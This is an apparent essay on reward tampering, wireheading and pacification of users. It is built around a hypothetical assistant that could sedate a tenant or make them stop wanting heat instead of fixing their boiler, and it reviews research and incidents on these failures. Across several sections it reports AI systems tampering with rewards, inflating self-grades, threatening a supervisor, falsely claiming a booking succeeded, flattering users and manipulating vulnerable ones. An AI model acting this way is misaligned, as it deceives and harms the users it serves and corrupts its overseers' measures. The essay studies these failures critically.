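A reward function is the rule, usually a program, that turns information about the world into a reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sort tampering by what the agent corrupts. The agent can tamper with the function itself, by rewriting the code or its output. It can tamper with the function's inputs, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its satellite receiver to appear to be at its destination. Where people train or correct the function, the agent can also tamper with their feedback. Everitt and colleagues class this as tampering with the function, because it also leaves the function different from the one people meant.

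They illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. If the agent stands on certain tiles, it can change the function itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses the tiles to make the function reward both objects, then collects them all.

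The remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent predict the future states each plan would lead to and score them with its current function. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will receive in future, using whatever function is in force at the time. The modified agent gains nothing by planning to rewrite the function, because the new version isn't used to score its plans.

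This also deals with feedback in some designs but not others. An agent that foresees that a corrected reward function will change how it acts later has a reason to avoid correction, and in the grid it keeps away from the user and collects rocks. A second version plans as though its current reward function will keep guiding its actions, so it neither avoids nor seeks correction and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. That result assumes, among other things, that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

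The agent can still tamper with its inputs in both versions. In another grid, it can in effect tape little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The current reward function, applied to the doctored future view, counts the pictures as diamonds and returns full reward. Everitt and colleagues address this problem with Hibbard's idea of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs. An agent that knows it taped up the pictures does not believe the diamonds are there, so it gets no reward for them.

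### Where the user fits

Everitt and Hutter considered a human judge in an earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), in which a person with a remote control takes the place of the reward function and hands out rewards directly. One of their imagined agents invents "hedonium", a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its supervisor an unlimited supply. In another example, the remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signals over an encrypted channel. The household robot gets round these protections by taking the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaking one whenever its reward falls below the maximum.

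They conclude that human reward creates more problems than it solves. An agent can run a scoring program to find out how it would rate a plan, but it can't check a plan against a person's wishes this way. It has to infer those wishes from rewards that it may already have corrupted, and very different wishes can fit the same rewards.

The tenant's place in the scheme depends on how the developer built the assistant.

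| How the assistant gets its reward | The tenant's role | What sedation changes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula converts the evening score | Sensor | The formula's input |
| The tenant's approval is itself the reward | Reward function | The reward function |
| A model learns from the tenant's ratings what to reward | Source of feedback | The training data |

The boiler assistant uses a fixed formula, so SEDATE still beats HELP if it judges its plans by today's formula. Basing the reward on the assistant's beliefs doesn't change the ranking either, because the assistant correctly believes that a sedated tenant feels almost no distress.

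If the tenant's approval is the reward, judging plans by the current reward function would mean asking the tenant, while alert, about a future in which they are sedated. This is sensible, and close to asking for consent, but the assistant can only estimate how the tenant would answer. A person's judgement is also not private in the required sense, because someone whose wishes change will spend their days differently, which gives the assistant further reasons to influence those wishes.

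A learned model lies somewhere in between. The current model will reject the plan if it has learned from an alert tenant that being drugged is bad, but will approve it if it has learned only to predict evening scores.

One tool in the 2019 paper does apply to tampering with the user's brain. The agent works out what reward function people would have taught it if it had followed some bland, safe policy, and it maximises that function in the real world. An assistant built this way would judge sedation by what the tenant would have taught it if it had never drugged them. Everitt and colleagues note several drawbacks. The method can require a lot of computing power, and the agent must understand how people form their feedback. The agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. It may also seek information too eagerly, for instance by forcefully interrogating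 the user. The method also needs feedback about more than mood. If the undrugged tenant had taught the assistant only that low scores are good, it would still choose SEDATE.

### Is drugging a user wireheading?

Writers disagree about how much "wireheading" covers. Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It clearly wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter or threatens the people who decide its reward. In Armstrong's view, it also wireheads if it builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster but not clearly wireheading, since it would raise atmospheric pressure. Armstrong concludes that an agent wireheads when, instead of pursuing its goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. "Narrow"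 means much smaller than the thing measured. If the domes grew and merged until they covered the planet, the AI would gradually go from wireheading to doing its task, and Armstrong accepts that some cases in between must be unclear.

Sedation resembles the domes. A barometer inside a dome is accurate, because the pressure around it really is high, and a sedated tenant who reports no distress may be accurate too. Armstrong's definition still counts the domes as wireheading, because a few pockets of air are tiny compared with the weather. Whether sedation counts depends on the developer's goal, which fits Armstrong's remark that "wireheading is in the eye of the beholder". If the goal was for the tenant's life to go well, the tenant's mood each evening is a similarly small part of it, so SEDATE is wireheading. MAKE CONTENT is less clear, because it alters the tenant's whole outlook, which is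 a larger part of a life. If the goal was only for the tenant to feel no distress, a drug that prevents distress achieves it.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, suggest that an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's in just two ways. In wireheading, the agent corrupts its own internal structure. In specification gaming, it exploits a flaw in how the designer wrote the reward, as when a boat-racing program circled one spot collecting points and never finished the race.

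They list six parts that a wireheading agent might corrupt: the reward signal, the reward function, the observations, the process that produces the observations, the agent's beliefs, and the rule for updating those beliefs. They tested the first four in grid worlds, each with one special tile. In the simplest version, stepping on the tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number the software could safely handle, roughly 10 quadrillion. Agents that planned only a short way ahead sometimes missed the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently used it.

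By this classification, an agent that acts only on the outside world does not wirehead. The tenant's brain is in the outside world, so drugging the tenant is specification gaming. Calling it wireheading would mean treating a tenant who types in scores as part of the assistant's sensor, which stretches the idea of internal structure a long way. Majha and colleagues also assume that no human is in the loop, so they did not design their categories for this case.

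The two answers partly reflect two points of view. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, reserves "wireheading" for tampering directly with the signal a learner learns from. One example it gives is dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine. If an assistant persuaded a tenant to take such a drug, the drug would wirehead the tenant, but the assistant's own reward signal would be working normally.

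Some readers of Armstrong's post doubted that the label matters. One argued that the solution is always a reward that matches the real goal, and another replied that different failures may need different solutions. The second reader seems right about drugged users. If a drug makes a tenant tick 0 while still miserable, the score is false, and a better measure of distress would expose it. If the drug removes the misery, the score is true, and an assistant with perfect sensors, secure code and accurate beliefs would still give the drug. "User wireheading" is a fair name for what happens to the tenant, but the developer's mistake is misspecification, because the reward covers only distress. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their methods don't solve misspecification, so a developer who adopted all of them would still have to decide what to reward besides low distress.

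### Might a capable agent refrain?

Tomasik (2014) argues that many agents will avoid wireheading without any special design. Some will be too dumb to know how, and others will be smart enough to realise that it would satisfy their present goals less well. Someone who wants their children to be safe, for example, has no reason to take a pill that only makes them believe the children are safe. Tomasik adds that evolution has selected against wireheading, since addicts who care more about the next hit than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes.

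Tomasik calls the argument speculative, and others are less hopeful. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* identifies a gap in the reasoning. Tomasik's smart agent already has goals about the outside world, but an agent that learns its goals from rewards has to guess what the rewards are for. It might conclude that people wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation could prove it wrong.

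Even if Tomasik is right that a capable agent will not fool itself about its goals, the argument offers a user little protection. If an assistant's goal is for the tenant to feel less distress, it can sedate the tenant without deceiving itself. The same understanding of its goal that keeps the assistant from writing zeros into its own score file also lets it recognise that sedation would achieve that goal.

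### Language models that grade themselves

Most of this work is theoretical or uses toy worlds. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Developers increasingly have models assess their own answers during training, and the paper examined what happens when that assessment also sets the reward.

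A short proof assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, that some action always produces a reward of 1 by corrupting the measurement, and that honest work never earns more than some lower amount on average. Corrupting the measurement is then always the better choice, however much the agent cares about the future. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the interesting question is whether training leads a model to take the corrupting action.

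The models had three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the Control condition, the reward was an external measure of the answer's quality. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, that grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the link between grade and reward.

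Llama's summaries show the effect most clearly. Under Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed around 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries under Selfgrade but only about 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that models start inflating grades sooner on ambiguous tasks, where honest effort is less certain to earn reward. Grade inflation and honest effort can also coexist, as when Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades while still getting about 75% of the answers right.

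Cutting the link between grade and reward reduced grade inflation but did not make the grades accurate. In the Honest condition, inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews but still about 0.55 for summaries. Some of that may come from ROUGE, the score used to measure summary quality, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version and so underrates good summaries that use different words. The gap between the conditions, roughly 0.37, is a better estimate of how much inflation the reward itself added.

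This is good evidence that agents that grade themselves can learn to exploit a corruptible measure within a few hundred rounds of ordinary training, without sophisticated planning. Africa and Ting caution that their models were small and that raising a grade is a very simple kind of tampering. Larger models might resist it, or do it more subtly. A model that understood its situation might also inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even when the grades do not affect its reward.

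The experiment doesn't show what happens when a user gives the grade. A model can raise its own grade by writing a higher number, but to raise a user's rating without improving anything, it has to change the user, who may notice, object or leave. That probably makes the behaviour harder to learn in training, though flattery is easy for a chatbot to produce. The fix that worked in the experiment is also harder to apply here. Africa and Ting could take grading away from the model because they had answer keys and reference summaries to use instead. A developer who wants to know whether a tenant is doing well has no answer key and usually has to ask the tenant.

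## Happiness as a machine's goal, and what a contented person may lack

A developer who wants a better reward than low distress might choose happiness. Hibbard (2001) proposed this in *Super-intelligent Machines*, years before turning to model-based utility functions. Machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into far more capable machines as their basic emotion, so that people's happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and might produce "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Hibbard already warned in that article that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. The model Hibbard proposed was a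 mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

### The dispute over smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), objected on a mailing list that quintillions of tiny mannequins, or a drug he called "euphoride", would satisfy Hibbard's machine. Hibbard (2003) replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with a loving family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction.

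Yudkowsky then asked, in a draft book chapter, whether such a machine might cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this was contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart is easier than sorting them as people would wish. He retells a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on new ones, because the researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Training examples always fit many concepts. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images 256 pixels square, and 2 raised to that number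 of ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats do not settle whether a molecular smiley counts as a smile. People would say no, but they would be drawing on everything else they care about, little of which is in the photographs.

Hibbard was right that recognition would improve, and current models easily tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile detector would not help. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles.

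In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) listed several safeguards, including counting dead people as maximally unhappy and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the exchange, objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should aim for "long-term life satisfaction", which nobody would see in a person in that state, and asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they clearly would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine's only goal was to make them happy. Powell's answer seems right, because even a machine that can predict people's objections has no reason to stop unless its goal gives those objections some weight.

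Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers did not foresee and would reject. A summary from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, goes through his examples. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles in a beaming grin. If the programmers forbid it to touch the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. It may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers intended.

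Critics such as Richard Loosemore reply that this assumes a style of AI that developers need not build. Today's assistants usually understand what people mean by an instruction. But if the reward is flawed, an assistant can understand every request correctly and still learn whatever behaviour lowers the evening score. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, expects similar difficulties with goals such as freedom or self-development, so replacing happiness with one of them would not be enough.

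### Letting the present person judge

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake. The machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, which is MAKE CONTENT on a larger scale. One of his refinements, having the machine keep relearning what satisfaction looks like as people changed, made this worse because people it had altered would help set the new standard.

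*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a repair that uses *V*(*a*, *b*), the value that a person with their outlook at time *a* places on their life at time *b*. The faulty machine maximises *V*(later, later), so it can gain by changing either the life or the outlook. The repaired machine maximises *V*(now, later) instead. It simulates each person as they are today, has the simulated person explore a possible future and rate it between 0 and 1, and averages the ratings over everyone. The machine therefore gains nothing by changing what people will want later, and in this it resembles Everitt and colleagues' agents that score plans with their current reward function.

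If the tenant as they are today were shown a future in which they lie drugged in a cold flat, they would presumably rate it near 0. They would probably also reject a future in which they had cheerfully stopped wanting anything, so the assistant would choose HELP. But this fix requires an extremely detailed model of each person, and Hibbard calls the whole design "collectivist and intrusive". It also relies on the tenant's present outlook being a good guide, which it may not be if years of hardship have shaped it.

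### What a hedonist can object to

Hibbard hopes that people will use advanced AI to add meaning to their lives and avoid a "hedonistic dead end". Some philosophers deny that hedonism is a dead end. Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a person's life goes for that person.

A hedonist can still object to SEDATE, because a drugged tenant enjoys very little. Over ten days, HELP causes 23 more points of distress than SEDATE. If pleasure counts on the same scale, HELP is better if the tenant gets more than 2.3 extra points of pleasure a day compared with sedation, which is easy to believe.

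MAKE CONTENT is harder for a hedonist to fault. HELP would have to give the tenant 2.2 more points of pleasure a day to be the better choice, and a tenant who has stopped wanting a warm flat may enjoy music and company as much as anyone. The hedonist can object, often correctly, that people who want nothing tend to neglect their health and lose their friends, so their pleasure will not last. But this is only an objection to carrying out MAKE CONTENT badly, because the assistant could also look after the tenant's health and company.

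### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, they would not know that the experiences came from a machine. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter, and 84% of respondents did in one survey and 71% in another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Nozick's defenders infer that contact with reality is good for people in itself, because that would best explain why so many people care about it.

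But people may prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that there has been a mix-up, that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and that he can unplug you if you like.

De Brigard gave three versions of this story to groups of 24 students. When the story gave no details about their real lives, 54% chose reality. Half did when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% did when told they were really in a maximum-security prison. Some accounts report only the 13% figure, but those students had a good reason to stay in the machine. The version without details allows the fairest comparison, in which nearly half would stay in a machine they were already in but few would enter one. The groups were small, but the difference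 suggests that familiarity matters.

Dan Weijers, who ran the survey in which 84% refused the machine, tried to measure how much changes to the scenario affect people's choices. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes a shift of 40 percentage points towards the machine to three changes. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger for 12, and making the stranger someone who had already spent half their life in a machine for another 12. With all three changes, a narrow majority chose the machine.

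Weijers's newer surveys suggest that much of what people value in reality is other people. Of 140 Americans offered a permanent place in a machine, 42% thought they should take it. The share was 68% in a second group of 101, who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. In the first survey, people who had felt depressed during the past week were also more willing to plug in. Weijers did not correct for the large number of traits tested, so this may be chance. If the link is real, the users an assistant is supposed to help are also the most likely to accept pacification.

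In one survey, acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when Nozick's machine was replaced with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. The pill is closer to what an assistant might really offer. Nozick's story is therefore weaker evidence against drugging a user than it first appears, since many people who would refuse to live in an illusion would accept a drug that made real life more pleasant.

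Hedonists have other replies. About a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's original survey ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, a moral reason that doesn't show life in the machine would be worse for them. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, although its users know where they are and meet real people there.

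Nozick's defenders have responded by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one simulated. If the real one still seems better, familiarity and faulty machinery cannot explain why. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement again explains the preference, since only the real life does any good to others. Besides, anyone who is less than certain of hedonism should prefer the real life, because they give up no pleasure by choosing it. That preference could be very weak, and a designer can learn little from it about how much comfort is worth giving up for reality.

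Valuing contact with reality rules out an assistant that forges a friendly letter from the landlord, but it gives no reason to object to MAKE CONTENT, because a tenant who no longer minds the cold still knows that the flat is cold. Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* offers a reason. He values people's freedom as well as their feelings, so it matters to him whether they reached a state through their own efforts or because someone manipulated them, even if they never find out.

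### Wanting less

Philosophers and economists worried about people coming to want less long before AI assistants existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have through a process they don't notice or control. He contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

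The economist Amartya Sen argued that happiness and satisfied desire are poor measures of how people are doing, because people who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop hoping for more. His best-known evidence is a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows. An assistant that used complaints to decide whom to help would have spent nearly all its time on the widowers, even though the widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

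Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed Sen's ideas, describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who lacked reliable clean water. Until a government programme taught them to expect better, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy and felt no anger about them.

Sen and Nussbaum's alternative is the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. A fasting person may eat as little as a starving person, but the fasting person could eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them bodily health (including adequate shelter), friendship, play, and the ability to form one's own idea of a good life.

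A hedonist can accept most of Sen's evidence. Perhaps the widows suffered as much as the widowers but complained less, in which case the survey understated their suffering. And even if they were content, food and medicine would probably have made them happier still. This second reply works for governments, which have few ways of making people happy without improving their lives, but not for an assistant that can produce the same happiness more easily by lowering its user's wants.

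A better reply is that adaptation can be an achievement. Many people with locked-in syndrome say they are happy, and it would be presumptuous to tell them that their lives are going badly because they can do less than before. But defenders of the capability approach don't need to say that. They can admire how someone has adapted to a loss nobody could prevent and still object when an assistant gets a user to adapt in the same way to avoid a dispute with a landlord.

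Each of these views suggests something different for a protective term to preserve.

| What the term preserves | Score for SEDATE | Score for MAKE CONTENT |
|---|---|---|
| Felt experience, including pleasure | Low, since the tenant enjoys little | High |
| Contact with reality | Low, since the tenant is barely aware of anything | High, if the assistant tells no lies |
| Capability | Low, with one goal in reach | High, if the term only counts goals in reach |
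| The person's endorsement | Low, if the assistant asks beforehand | Low beforehand, high afterwards |

Endorsement is the only test that rules out MAKE CONTENT in every version of the story, and only if the assistant asks before it has any influence. But a tenant who has lived through ten winters without heating might readily agree to stop minding the cold. Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach handles this case better, because a flat without heating is inadequate shelter whatever its occupant has learned to accept. Each test therefore covers cases that the other misses. Formal measures of capability, which only count reachable goals, lose part of that advantage because they ignore which capabilities matter.

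### Whether a richer measure is enough

Many people would reply that the developer should measure wellbeing properly. *Happiness*, a section of the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, describes an attempt in which researchers had people rate written scenarios for pleasantness and trained a model to predict the ratings. The resulting wellbeing function, *W*, gives a number to any situation someone can describe. Pulling a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three scores −4.6, and leaving the lever alone scores −7.9. Touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger scores −6. Amazon's Alexa once suggested this to a 10-year-old girl who had asked for a challenge, and a system that used *W* could have filtered out the suggestion.

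The textbook also describes an "artificial conscience" for agents with other goals. The agent estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the conscience subtracts a penalty γ from that estimate if predicted wellbeing falls below a threshold τ. This works better against accidents with chargers than against pacification. If *W* tracks how a situation feels, a threshold strict enough to catch a day of distress at 6 penalises HELP for its first three days and does not penalise SEDATE. A looser threshold penalises neither.

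But *W* has an advantage over the evening score because the people who supplied its ratings are not the tenant and have not been drugged. They would probably give "my assistant keeps me sedated" a low rating. They might still give "I feel calm and the cold no longer bothers me" a high one, because that description leaves out the sedation and *W* depends only on what the description mentions.

The textbook acknowledges that a powerful AI told to increase happiness might wirehead everyone. It suggests objective goods theory, which holds that things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Autonomy would also be one of these goods, so imposing an experience on someone would rarely improve their life. The textbook leaves open how much the other goods add if nothing counts as good for people unless it respects their autonomy and makes them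 happy.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. In their view, training on users' preferences is not enough, because people may prefer flattery to truth. They also think that banning harms one at a time becomes harder as systems grow more capable, whereas a positive aim could guide a system in situations that no list of harms covers.

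The paper combines four families of theory about wellbeing. Hedonic theories value pleasure, and conative theories value getting what one wants. Objective list theories value certain goods whether or not they bring pleasure or are wanted, and perfectionist theories value the exercise of human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. SEDATE does badly on nearly all four. MAKE CONTENT does well on the hedonic and conative theories, since a tenant who wants nothing has no frustrated desires, but badly on the other two. The choice between HELP and MAKE CONTENT would depend on how the developer weighted the four. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not fix the weights.

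Laukkonen and colleagues guard against paternalism mainly by proposing that users choose their own goals. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else sets for the user. The distinction is useful, but it becomes less clear when the assistant talks to the tenant every evening and can influence which goals they choose.

Pacification is also hard to measure. Surveys of flourishing typically ask people to rate their own health, relationships and sense of purpose, and a tenant whom the assistant had made content could give top marks throughout. Adding questions on other topics does not solve this, because the same person answers them. Detecting pacification requires some information from a source other than the user, such as whether the boiler works.

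### The complexity of value

The complexity-of-value thesis raises a more general doubt about richer measures. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that no short description of an AI's goals will lead to good results. "Short" refers to algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing described. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People often pursue one of these through another, but a powerful optimiser that pursued only happiness would find ways to produce it without freedom.

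According to the thesis, human values contain many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and value is fragile, meaning that a slightly wrong description can lose nearly everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the first claim with someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a perfect simulation. Each correction adds a requirement that the earlier ones did not imply. To illustrate fragility, he imagines an AI that understands everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to live it.

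The weakest argument is that no simple principle can capture human values. Yudkowsky notes that almost no 1,000-byte string can be compressed even to 990 bytes, and concludes that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail. But that is true of strings picked at random, and human values are the product of evolution and culture, which leave patterns. Fragility is also a matter of degree, because the damage from leaving out one value depends on how hard the system optimises and whether it gains by sacrificing that value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

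The thesis also applies most directly to goals that programmers write by hand. Image generators have learned from examples to produce convincing human faces, though nobody can write down the rules for one. A learned wellbeing function might capture many values in the same way. Yudkowsky replies that a system learns only the distinctions its examples contain. People have written little about someone whose assistant has carefully talked them out of their desires, so a function trained on ordinary descriptions of life may have no reliable basis for scoring MAKE CONTENT.

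The protective terms researchers have proposed are all short formulas, so if the thesis is right, none of them describes a good life. Some reward the complexity of the user's life, which is different from the complexity of what people value. But a regulariser has to do less than a complete goal. It only has to make helping the tenant score higher than every way of changing the tenant that the assistant can find, and it can leave open what would make the tenant's winter go well.

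## Evidence from chatbots and their users

It would be unethical to test whether an assistant would drug a real tenant if given the means, so the nearest evidence comes from chatbots that researchers and companies have trained on approval or emotion scores, and from trials of how chatbots affect their users. A chatbot can earn a better score without solving anything if it changes what people report, lowers what they want, or leaves them less able to think and act. The results below vary widely in how relevant they are to these three routes, and some are not relevant to any of them.

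### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to please simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It replied to users' messages, while other language models played the users and rated its replies as those users would. A training method called KTO then made the model more likely to write replies like the best-rated ones and less likely to write ones like the worst-rated. The researchers repeated this cycle in each of four settings until the ratings stopped rising.

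| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting the user's wish to drink, gamble, steal and so on | To encourage the user | Altered reports |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | Altered reports or lowered wants |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks | Altered reports, by way of pleasure |
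| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Altered reports |

In the booking setting, the model had a booking tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This question is a small example of MAKE CONTENT, because a user who no longer wants a flight has no reason to give a poor rating for not getting one.

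Because it seemed unlikely that every user would reward bad advice in therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which only some did. Those users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the profiles did not reveal that anyone was gullible, which suggests that the model can use any clue to who gives generous ratings.

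This kind of targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to exploit 2% of its users. Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

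Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even at 75% of the data, this did little to stop the harmful replies in therapy talk, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped inventing bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, a harm that is harder to recognise. The boiler assistant would similarly switch to another harm if its developer blocked only SEDATE.

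Real people may not resemble these simulated users. Williams and colleagues instructed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't measure how many people would rate a chatbot this way. They do show that if a few such people exist and a chatbot can recognise them, ordinary training may teach it to single them out. The models were small by today's standards, but larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

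The experiments also do not show lasting changes in anyone. Most conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was unstable. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour they saw "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. Encouraging a user to take drugs could well damage their ability to think, but the users were simulated, so the experiment could not measure any loss of ability.

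### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trouble with ratings from real users. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

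OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. On this account, the main signal acted as a regulariser that was still in the objective but had too little weight relative to the other terms.

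The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. A model that flatters people will tend to do well on any test of whether people like it, so the A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

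The incident is evidence of altered reports, because approval looked good while the advice got worse. It is weaker evidence of pacification, because a chatbot that fuels people's anger does little to lower their distress. Approval and calm are different proxies, and a system that maximises approval may sometimes upset people more. The incident also doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

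### Emotion as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, came closer to the boiler assistant by using a simulated user's feelings as the reward. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played users who each had a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user worked out how the reply had made them feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasted up to ten turns. If *e* is the emotion score at the end, the reward for the whole conversation was

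*r* = *e* / 100

Apart from the direction of the scale, this is almost the same as the tenant's evening rating.

Training raised the average final score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest commercial models of the time, scored 82.4. Training also reduced the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 from 76% to 9%, while the model's performance in mathematics and programming hardly changed.

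Wang and colleagues also tracked how the model achieved this. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), its replies began well below zero and finished at about +4. Another analysis found that "deep empathy" became about eight times as common during training, while advice stayed rare. These findings partly conflict, because a model that rarely gave advice can't have been very focused on solutions at the start. Another language model judged the replies in both analyses, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

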